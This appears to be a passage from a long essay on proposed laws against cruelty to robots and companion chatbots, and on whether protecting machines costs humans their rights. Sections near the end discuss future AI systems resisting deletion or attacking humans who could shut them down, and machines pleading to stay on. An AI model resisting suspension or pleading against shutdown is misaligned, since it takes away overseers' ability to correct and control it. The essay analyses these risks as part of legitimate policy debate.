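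The police would also seldom learn of a robot dog being beaten in a private house. The best evidence might be the dog's own recordings, if it has a camera and sends them to its maker. A state that relied on those recordings would be using a family's robot to gather evidence against them, which is the opposite of what the Bensoussans wanted when they proposed a right to privacy for household robots.

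If the man posts a video, he gives the prosecutor the evidence needed. Posting it is speech, and after *Stevens* courts would probably strike down a separate ban on such videos. But filming can make it harder to punish the kicking, because someone who destroys a robot for an audience may be trying to convey a message. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a protester who had burned an American flag. The Texas law made it a crime to mistreat a flag in a way that the person knew would seriously offend others. The Court held that the state could not punish him for expressing a message that people found offensive.

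A robot cruelty law could face the same objection if the state's only reason for it were that people hate to watch robots being beaten. Suppose a worker who has lost his job to a humanoid robot buys one, beats it to pieces outside the company's headquarters and streams the beating. Onlookers are upset partly because they understand what he means. The state would have a better case if it argued that beating lifelike robots makes people more violent, since that reason has nothing to do with his message. But it would then need to show that the danger is serious, and nobody has good evidence for that. If he beat the robot in his own kitchen, with no audience and no message, a court would demand much less justification from the state. Darling expects public feeling to produce the law, but that feeling would be a weak legal defence of it in the most public cases.

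A cruelty offence would need an exception for testing, because engineers have to find out what happens when people knock a robot over. Without one, companies might test their robots less and sell machines that fall on people. The exception would cover the Boston Dynamics employee who kicked Spot, even if Spot were social enough to be a protected machine. That kick was one of those that aroused the public sympathy that is supposed to lead to such a law.

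Somebody who smashes robots for an online audience could try to use the exemption by calling his channel a durability test. Because the draft says "genuine", courts would have to decide whether he was trying to learn something about the robot. They could look at whether he measured anything or had a reason to repeat the test many times. People who film themselves crushing phones already make similar claims, and some of them do produce useful information.

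### Insults, deletion and retirement

Legislators could delete the draft's requirement of a body and forbid "cruel mistreatment" of companion chatbots, but they would then have to define which words are cruel. A user who tells a chatbot that it is worthless may be venting after a bad day, or may be a novelist who wants a heroine's reply to her violent husband. Safety testers also send abusive messages to see how a system responds. The words could be identical in all these cases, so the offence would depend on the user's purpose. That would add to the free-speech objection, since people would have to explain to a court why they typed something to a machine in private.

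It is unclear what deleting a companion character would harm. A typical character consists of a written description, some settings and a store of past conversations. The model that produces its replies also serves many other users, and it keeps running after one of them deletes her companion. If she saved the description and conversations, she could perhaps restore the character later, so it is hard to say whether deleting it killed it. The conversations also contain her personal data, which European law lets people have erased in many circumstances. A ban on deleting characters could force her to leave a record of her most private thoughts on a company's computers.

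The creator of a public character may delete something that thousands of other people talk to. Those users lose a companion and may have a fair complaint, but it is about how the creator treated them, not the character.

A law against beating or burning robots would also not cover a company retiring a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, after which the company may keep the model's weights in storage. To forbid retirement, a law would have to require companies to run old models for as long as anybody wanted them, including models that have security flaws or tend to encourage delusions. It would also have to specify how many copies must run, since a company could otherwise comply by running a single copy that nobody uses.

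Robots with bodies can be retired too. In December 2024 the American company Embodied, which made a robot companion for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working because they depended on its servers. Moxie clearly meets the draft's definition of a protected machine, but the draft covers beating, burning or breaking a robot, not switching off a server. It would therefore apply to a father who threw a Moxie across the room, but not to the company that disabled all of them at once. Children who loved their Moxies were much more likely to lose them through the company's decision than through that kind of violence.

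### Rules for the people who make the machines

Most of the losses that attached users suffer come from companies, so some scholars and governments have looked to regulate companies. In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), the American law professor Woody Hartzog imagines a family that has grown fond of its robot vacuum cleaner. The robot appears to be ailing, and the family can help it by paying for an upgrade. Hartzog argues that the Federal Trade Commission is well placed to deal with such robots.

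The cough is deceptive if the vacuum cleaner works perfectly, because its maker has misled the family about the product. If the vacuum cleaner does need new software, the cough is a theatrical but truthful signal. The commission could then ask whether the practice is unfair, which requires a substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. An upgrade may cost little, but small losses to many customers can add up to a substantial injury. It is harder to show that people cannot reasonably avoid the injury, since the family knows that the vacuum cleaner isn't ill and they can decline to pay. But if pity for machines is as involuntary as Darling believes, knowing this may not help them much, especially when their child is crying.

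Consumer law holds the maker responsible for the cough, whereas a cruelty law that covered neglect might hold the family responsible. Consumer law could also address cases like Moxie's by requiring companies to tell buyers how long the servers will run or to let owners keep the robots working without the servers. But it gives other people no way to make the man in Provo leave his robot dog alone.

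China has gone further in regulating the companies behind humanlike chatbots. Its rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. It would have required companies to remind users that they were talking to AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave, give notice before withdrawing a service and avoid manipulating users' emotions. All these duties concern the user's welfare. Although the rules were written for people who become attached to AI characters, they gave companies a reason to remove some of those characters. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported, in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, that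 the two companies were going to switch off agents that users had customised.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, would prefer that nobody built machines that seem to need protection. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he warns that companies could soon combine fluent language, memory, an empathetic personality and claims of inner experience into what he calls seemingly conscious AI. He expects many people to believe these systems are conscious and to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He therefore asks companies not to claim or suggest that their systems are conscious, and to leave out features that give that impression. His proposal would prevent the first step in Darling's forecast, in which lifelike cues make people see a mind in a machine. It resembles Flattery's design principle, but Suleyman worries that people will believe a machine's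 apparent pain is real, not that ignoring it will harden them.

Suleyman's approach depends on companies agreeing to reduce the warmth and personality they profit from, and the protests over GPT-4o suggest that some customers would object. The approach would also work just as well on a machine that had experiences, so if a future system could suffer, training it never to mention feelings would remove the clearest warning that it was suffering.

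The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo argue in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025) that designers should make artificial systems provoke emotional reactions that fit the systems' real capacities and moral status. A toaster, for example, should not be made to beg for its life. It would be equally wrong to put a machine that mattered morally in a plain grey box that people would crush without hesitation. Under both this policy and Suleyman's, designers of a robot dog that feels nothing should leave out the whimper.

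The two proposals differ over a machine whose status is uncertain. Suleyman would have it present itself as a tool. Schwitzgebel's policy is hard to apply, because designers cannot match a machine's appearance to a status that nobody knows. He has argued elsewhere that people should avoid building such machines, but a company may not realise that it has built one, and experts may disagree about whether it has. A chatbot might be designed to express the doubt honestly, by saying that nobody knows whether it feels anything. It would be much harder to convey that doubt through a robot's face or a robot dog's whimper.

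## Whether protecting machines takes anything from human rights

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described how a Starship delivery robot had trapped her in the road by blocking the ramp up to the pavement. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, use her story to argue that a debate about whether such robots have a right to be there starts from the wrong concern and is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim."

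Many critics of robot rights fear a zero-sum contest, in which machines gain at people's expense. The fear covers three separate claims, and different evidence would confirm each one:

- People have a limited stock of sympathy and attention, so caring about machines makes them care less about humans. An experiment could confirm this by persuading half its participants, chosen at random, to feel for robots, and finding that they then did less than the others for people in need.
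- Governments and charities have limited money and staff, so enforcing a law for machines leaves less for people. Budgets and case records could confirm this, if police or charities dropped human cases when they took on robots.
- A machine's right can conflict directly with a human right, so that a person loses a case he would otherwise have won. A statute or judgment with that effect would confirm it.

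Ackerman's experience does not support any of these claims, because the robot that blocked the ramp had no rights. But a law protecting the robot could have made things worse for her if it had stopped her from shoving the robot aside.

### Attention and status

Birhane and van Dijk mainly argue that debating robot rights "keeps putting focus on (non-existent) machines, instead of on real people." They list harms that AI already does to people, such as biased software in hiring and policing, and badly paid piecework labelling images to train the systems. They also compare the Roomba with Sophia, a humanoid robot that fits the popular picture of an intelligent machine but has rudimentary abilities. The Roomba gets little attention, though it can map the inside of people's homes.

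The debate over robot rights may draw attention away from harmed people, but Birhane and van Dijk don't measure whether it does. A philosopher who stopped writing about robot rights might write about biased software instead, or might return to studying Kant. The debate can also draw attention to harmed people, as when Birhane and van Dijk used it to write about image labellers.

Birhane and van Dijk's position also leaves room for something close to a cruelty law. They note that participants in Milgram's obedience experiments did no injustice to the actor who pretended to be shocked, yet some suffered badly because they believed they had hurt or even killed a man. They conclude that nobody can treat a robot unjustly either, but that society may have reasons to reject practices that make people worse. A legislator who agreed could use the indirect-duty argument to ban the abuse of robots without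 granting them any rights.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made an earlier and blunter case in her 2010 essay "Robots Should Be Slaves". She argued that people own robots and decide what they are for, and that treating robots as persons dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about resources and responsibility. Birhane and van Dijk share her priorities but reject the word "slave". A slave is a human being whom others use as a machine, so anyone who calls a robot a slave has already imagined it as human. Bryson's warning applies most directly to personhood, but it could extend to a cruelty law that encouraged people to think of robots as victims.

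Other critics point to governments that honour machines while denying status to people. In a 2014 article on human rights and robot rights in Japan, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson worried that robots might acquire civil status ahead of human residents. In 2010 the city of Nanto gave the robot seal PARO its own household register, a document that Japan reserves for its nationals. Families of Korean descent who have lived in Japan for generations without citizenship cannot have one. When Saudi Arabia made the robot Sophia a citizen in 2017, critics noticed that it appeared without a headscarf or a male guardian. Saudi women at the time needed a guardian's permission to travel abroad.

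These comparisons are embarrassing for the governments concerned, but they don't show that the machines took anything from anyone. If Saudi Arabia had refused Sophia citizenship, no woman would have gained the right to travel. It granted the honour partly because it could do so without giving anything up. The honour may have distracted people from the guardianship rules by making the country look modern, or it may have publicised those rules by giving critics a memorable contrast. To show that Sophia's citizenship harmed women's rights, somebody would have to find out which effect was larger.

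The sociologist Antonio Casilli makes a similar comparison in *The Rank Hypocrisy of “AI Welfare”* (2025). Responding to a magazine article that asked whether AI should have the right to strike and join unions, he accuses Silicon Valley of wanting rights for machines that it denies to workers. This charge can be fair even if dropping the talk of AI welfare would not win the workers a union. If a company cited its AI's interests as a reason to refuse its employees something, that would be evidence that protecting machines can take something from people.

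Another common example is a security robot in San Francisco. In 2017 the city's Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals was using it near homeless people, who accused it of harassing them. Somebody reportedly put a tarp over the robot, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors, and the charity withdrew it. The charity had evidently shown too little sympathy for the people nearby, but it didn't deploy the robot out of sympathy for robots, and the robot made those people's lives worse without having any rights.

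### Whether sympathy runs out

Obeying a law that only forbids something takes little attention. Verdict (2018) makes this point about animals, in reply to the claim that time spent on animal rights is time lost to human rights. Almost everyone takes part in exploiting animals every day, mostly by eating them, so advocates are largely asking people to stop doing something. Obeying a law against smashing robots would likewise take no time, and only a few people would spend time campaigning for it.

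Darling compares the worry that affection for machines will displace affection for people to an earlier worry about pets. She told Selinger that when dogs became part of the American family, some psychologists feared that people too attached to their pets would lose the capacity for warm relationships with humans, and might even stop having babies. She considers them obviously wrong and concludes that "Developing new relationships doesn't have to diminish old ones." The precedent is reassuring about robot dogs but less so about companion chatbots, because a dog cannot discuss its owner's problems, so the owner still has a reason to call a friend. Even if chatbots did displace friends, a law against abusing chatbots would not be the cause.

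The best-known evidence on sympathy comes from attitudes to animals. Park and Valentino (2019), in *Animals Are People Too*, combined national opinion surveys with a comparison of animal rights laws in the fifty American states. The survey data came from the General Social Survey in 1993, 1994 and 2008 and covered roughly 1,500 Americans, according to their summary in Good Authority. People who supported animal rights were also more likely to support disadvantaged or marginalised groups of people. Similarly, states with stronger animal rights laws tended to have laws more supportive of these groups.

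Concern for animals and concern for people tend to go together, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the first generally replaced the second. But a positive correlation across people does not rule out a trade-off within each person. Rich people spend more than poor people on both restaurants and holidays, but they still can't spend the same pound on both. Similarly, compassionate people might care more than others about both animals and humans, and still do a little less for humans after joining an animal charity. The state comparison has only fifty cases, and general political outlook could explain much of it.

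*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, a 2025 study, found a similar link when it compared two unusually altruistic groups with a control group. Participants who gave moral worth to a wider range of beings, including stigmatised people and animals, were more likely to endorse helping people they had no connection to. Concern for machines may follow the same pattern, since the more selfish participants in the game where people could harm a chatbot for money were more willing to do so. All of this evidence is correlational, but it suggests that people who care about nonhumans usually care about people too.

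*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) can seem to show that concern for nonhumans takes away from concern for people. Its seven studies found that American liberals direct more of their compassion to larger, looser groups than conservatives do. Compared with conservatives, liberals showed more concern for friends relative to family, and for the world relative to the nation. In one task, participants divided 100 "moral units" among circles ranging from their immediate family to animals, plants and rocks. Liberals gave relatively more to nonhumans, and some commentators have taken this to mean that they care less about people.

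The task cannot show that, because its rules require anyone who gives more to nonhumans to give less to humans. Imagine a woman who cares about people at 9 on a scale of 10 and about robots at 0. She has 100 units to divide between the two, so she gives all of them to people. A year later she has grown fond of a robot dog. She now cares about robots at 1 and still cares about people at 9, so she gives 90 units to people and 10 to robots. The task would record a ten-unit fall in her concern for people, although she would do as much for them as ever. A fixed budget is a reasonable way to compare priorities, as Waytz and colleagues were doing, but it can't test whether sympathy itself is limited, because the researcher sets the limit.

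Scales of moral expansiveness let people rate each being separately. *Moral expansiveness short form* describes degrees of concern that run from recognising basic moral rights to accepting deep personal obligations, and a participant who rates a chimpanzee highly can rate a stranger just as highly. The polls on AI work the same way. But participants give up nothing by rating a being highly, so separate ratings have the opposite fault of missing any trade-off that appears only when someone has to make a sacrifice.

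One line of research tests machines directly and gives Bryson some support. In experiments that Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill published in 2024, people who saw machines display social and emotional abilities then saw other people as less human and were more willing to accept mistreatment of them. The proposed explanation is that people who put machines and humans in one category lower their view of humans towards their view of machines. The experiments varied what the machines seemed able to do, not whether anyone protected them, so they are better evidence for making machines less lifelike than against a cruelty law, which would apply to lifelike machines that already exist.

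To test the law's effect, researchers could show a randomly chosen half of the participants a film arguing that people should not torment robots, and show the rest an unrelated film of the same length. They would then give every participant £20 to keep or donate to a charity for homeless people. Because participants can keep the money, sympathy for robots does not automatically reduce what the charity gets. If those who saw the robot film still gave less, that would be evidence that concern for robots competes with concern for people.

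### Money and enforcement

In the short run, a police force has a fixed number of officers, so any hours they spend investigating a beaten robot dog are hours they can't spend investigating a beaten child. This form of the zero-sum claim is true, and the only question is how many hours are at stake. If a force of 1,000 officers had the equivalent of two working full-time on cruelty to machines, it would lose 0.2% of its capacity for other work. Whether that matters depends on what those two would otherwise have done, and anyone who thinks the law has no benefit will consider even 0.2% too much.

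Over a longer period, a cause can bring in new money and people, as the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) did. In 1874 Henry Bergh and the society's lawyer, Elbridge Gerry, helped rescue Mary Ellen Wilson, a ten-year-old New York girl whose guardian beat her. They then helped found the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, which took its methods and most of its name from the ASPCA and is generally considered the first organisation of its kind.

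One case from the 1870s cannot show that a society for robots would do the same for people. Bergh's supporters believed that both horses and children suffer, so they could easily extend their concern from one to the other. People who protect robots only because the robots are cute might have no such principle to extend. Still, the case shows that money and organisation for one group can become available to another.

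### When a machine's right meets a human one

Whether a robot's legal rights conflict directly with human rights depends on which rights the robot has, and stronger rights would create more conflict. Gunkel observes that both sides of the robot rights debate tend to assume that everything is either a person or property, a division he considers arguably arbitrary. If those were the only two options, any protection beyond property law would make the robot a person and a possible rival to human beings. A law against cruelty to robots avoids this because it restricts what people may do without making the robot a person.

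In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel describes an extreme case in which some AI systems are 15% likely to be conscious persons and 85% likely to be ordinary artifacts, and society treats them all as full equals of humans as a precaution. In an emergency, rescuers would then have to save two of these systems and let one human die, although the expected number of persons saved would be only 0.3. If the rescuers instead weighted each system by its probability of being a person, it would take at least seven to outweigh one human.

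The blog Continuations warns that AIs with the same rights as people would very quickly outcompete humans. It argues that society should first be quite sure that a machine's consciousness is commensurable with a person's, a framing it credits to the writer Erik Hoel. Copying makes equal rights dangerous because software can be duplicated in an afternoon, and each copy would add another vote, welfare payment and claim to rescue. Protection from torture takes little more from people as machines multiply, because someone already forbidden to set fire to one robot dog loses almost no further freedom when a company makes a million more.

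In *The Coming Robot Rights Catastrophe* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Schwitzgebel considers giving machines a weaker status, like that of vertebrate animals. People could not needlessly delete such a system or make it suffer, but human interests would easily outweigh its interests. Rescuers who had to choose between such systems and a human would then save the human. He also expects that once machines can plead in words, people who think the machines might be conscious will understandably want to respect those pleas, so the weaker status might not satisfy everyone for long.

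In Europe, giving robots legal personhood could also give them human rights, even if nobody intended that. EJIL:Talk!'s *Robots and Human Rights* points out that a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights gives the right to property to every "natural or legal person", which includes companies. If a country allowed robots to own assets and go to court, a robot might argue that the state could not take its assets without compensation or deny it a fair trial. The Inter-American Court, by contrast, protects companies only for the sake of the humans behind them. *Robots and Human Rights* favours treating robots the same way, so if an old man wants to leave his money to his care robot, his interest is the one that deserves consideration.

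Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking robot rights metaphysically, ethically, and legally*, also think that corporate rights are the best comparison, but they find it alarming. They argue that corporate rights have often undermined elections and the rights of workers and consumers. They fear that a company could program its technology to claim a right to be left alone by the state, and so escape responsibility for what the technology does. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) similarly argues that the rich have used corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid accountability, and that robot personhood would give them another way to do this.

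*Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. One argument it examines presents AI rights as a counterweight to the power that companies hold over AI systems, and this argument does not depend on the systems being conscious. It has some plausibility because activists already seek legal standing for rivers and forests, usually against companies, as Pluralistic's *Rights for robots* notes. But unlike a river, a machine has a manufacturer. Somebody has to speak for the machine in court, and if the manufacturer chooses that person or trains the machine's opinions, the right adds to the manufacturer's power. AI rights would counter that power only if an independent guardian held them against the manufacturer.

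Giving machines rights can also reduce conflict with humans. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers future systems that can pursue their own long-term plans and want things that humans do not. If humans may shut such a system down or take its resources at will, it has little to lose by attacking them, and humans have a reason to strike first. The paper proposes basic private-law rights, such as the right to make enforceable contracts, so that both sides can gain more from trade than from fighting. Whether this would work depends on the system's power rather than on anyone's affection for it, since a party that expects to win outright has less reason to bargain.

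### The right to exist and the off-switch

The most serious possible conflict is over shutting down AI systems, because human survival could be at stake. Suleyman wrote in September 2026 that AI agents are "internally hollow", in an opinion piece carried by Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He also believes that models trained to think they have feelings and rights would be harder to control and, with that added difficulty, a catastrophic threat to civilisation, according to Prensa Libre's *Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos*. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Harari have also objected that rights for AI would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system.

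Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, test this objection against American law. They assume the hardest case, in which the law recognises some future AI as a natural person with something like an absolute right to go on existing. They distinguish a kill-switch, which deletes the system permanently, from an off-switch, which suspends it and stores its weights and current state so it can be restarted. Deletion might violate that right, but suspension leaves the system intact. Courts already balance one person's rights against the safety of others and require fair procedures when the state restricts somebody's liberty. Alexander and Simon find that these principles would permit suspension in almost every case that matters for safety, provided somebody regularly reviewed whether the system was still dangerous.

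Quarantine is a helpful comparison. Health officials can confine a man who may be carrying a deadly infection, even though he has done nothing wrong. He keeps his right to life, so they could not kill him to stop the infection from spreading.

Alexander and Simon admit that rights would mean more paperwork, but they argue that an advanced system may resist if it expects people to delete it at will. Filing papers to suspend a cooperative system, they say, would be easier than overpowering a hostile one. This is a prediction, and a system that wanted to avoid suspension as much as deletion would resist either way. Alexander and Simon do not want rights for present systems, and they do not recommend building machines that would qualify.

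Their legal argument answers the claim that a right to exist would make shutdown unlawful. It is less reassuring when operators must act quickly, since a dangerous system might do its damage in minutes. The law would have to let them suspend the system first and justify it afterwards, as it does in other emergencies. Suspension could also effectively become deletion if every review found the system too dangerous to restart. The system's lawyers would then have a reason to challenge the suspension, and people would have to keep guarding the stored copy against theft for as long as it existed.

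A person who is legally allowed to switch a machine off may still not do it. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, nearly a third of the people who heard the robot Nao's plea left it on. They could have turned it on again later, so sympathy may stop people from suspending a machine even when suspension is reversible. An operator who has worked with a system for years might hesitate longer than a student who had known Nao for ten minutes. Alexander and Simon's scheme could reduce this problem by giving the decision to somebody who has never talked to the machine.

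### Two questions about the same law

A law that arises from attachment may or may not cost people something important, and so may a law that arises for another reason, as these examples show:

| | People lose something important | People lose little |
|---|---|---|
| **People adopt it because they feel for machines** | A city fond of its delivery robots makes it a crime to move one, even to clear a wheelchair ramp (invented) | A state bans torturing robot dogs, with exceptions for repair, testing and safety (invented) |
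| **People adopt it for another reason** | A legislature makes robots liable for the injuries they cause, but they have no money to pay the victims (a risk that critics saw in the EU's "electronic persons") | Anthropic lets Claude end a session with a user who is repeatedly cruel (a company's rule) |

The top row contains only invented cases because no government appears to have passed an attachment-driven law for machines. Birhane and colleagues suggest a real parallel for the top left cell. American gun owners are often intensely attached to their weapons, and Birhane and colleagues argue that the Supreme Court has put the owners' rights above public safety. The parallel is imperfect because gun rights protect what owners may do with an object, whereas a cruelty law restricts it. Owners also defend those rights by appealing to self-defence and the Constitution, so attachment is at most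 part of the explanation. But the example shows how attachment to an object could help sustain a law that makes other people less safe.

In late September 2026 an anonymous programmer built what the press called an AI torture chamber, which made chatbots express unbearable anguish. Some people called the experiment evil, and sceptics called those people delusional. About a week later, according to Prensa Libre, Anthropic said it would soon forbid users to abuse Claude. Users may still express frustration, but the model can end the session if they are repeatedly cruel. The outrage may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic's stated reason is that some AI tools might be conscious, so the rule belongs in the bottom row.

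The cases of Ackerman and the homeless people in San Francisco show that machines can harm people even when no law protects the machines. These people needed rules about where companies may put robots, and opposing robot rights would not have helped them.

The table also shows a problem with the idea of a contest between robots and humans. If a robot feels nothing, a law protecting it does not benefit it. When someone loses out under such a law, the people who gain are those who are fond of the robot, those who dislike seeing violence, and the company that owns it. The conflict over such machines is therefore among humans. Birhane and colleagues make the same point when they ask what robot rights would mean for the people who own, use, develop and are affected by the machines. A real contest between machines and humans would require machines with interests of their own, as in Schwitzgebel's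 rescue.

### Where the two concerns meet

Criminal penalties would be the most direct way for attachment to robots to affect human rights, because a cruelty offence punishes people. Those most likely to attack a robot in public include people with a grievance against it. If a cruelty law had covered the San Francisco robot, whoever knocked it over could have been prosecuted for cruelty as well as damage. The early British animal laws were enforced almost entirely against working-class offenders, and a robot law enforced in the street could be used against homeless people or workers whom robots had replaced. Legislators could limit this by setting a small fine instead of prison, and by letting people move or disable a robot that obstructs or threatens them. The model offence already excuses anyone defending people or property, but a court might doubt that a woman stuck behind a robot on a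 ramp is defending herself, so the law should mention obstruction.

The wording of a cruelty law would also determine whether it affected shutdown. An offence of beating, burning or breaking a robot would leave everyone free to switch it off, but an offence of causing a machine to show distress could cover an operator who shuts down a system that pleads to stay on. Companies can train a system to plead, or it may learn to do so from human writing, so the second offence could make the most manipulative machines the hardest to turn off. An explicit exception for suspending a machine would solve this, and the law could still stop people from torturing robot dogs.

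Companies would have the clearest motive to take advantage of people's sympathy for robots. Under Darling's suggested definition of a protected robot, a delivery firm could add eyes and a cheerful voice to its machines and claim protection under a cruelty law as well as property law. The public would pay for the extra prosecutions, and pedestrians would have to be more careful around the firm's equipment. Andrzej Porębski, who studies AI and law at the Jagiellonian University in Poland, expects companies to also use belief in conscious AI to blame the AI, rather than themselves, for its mistakes.

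A legislature could remove much of the advantage to companies by excluding the robots they operate in public places, since vandalism laws already protect those robots. It could also protect only robots that give way to people, and state that the law does not reduce the owner's liability. Companies would probably lobby against such limits, using videos of battered robots.
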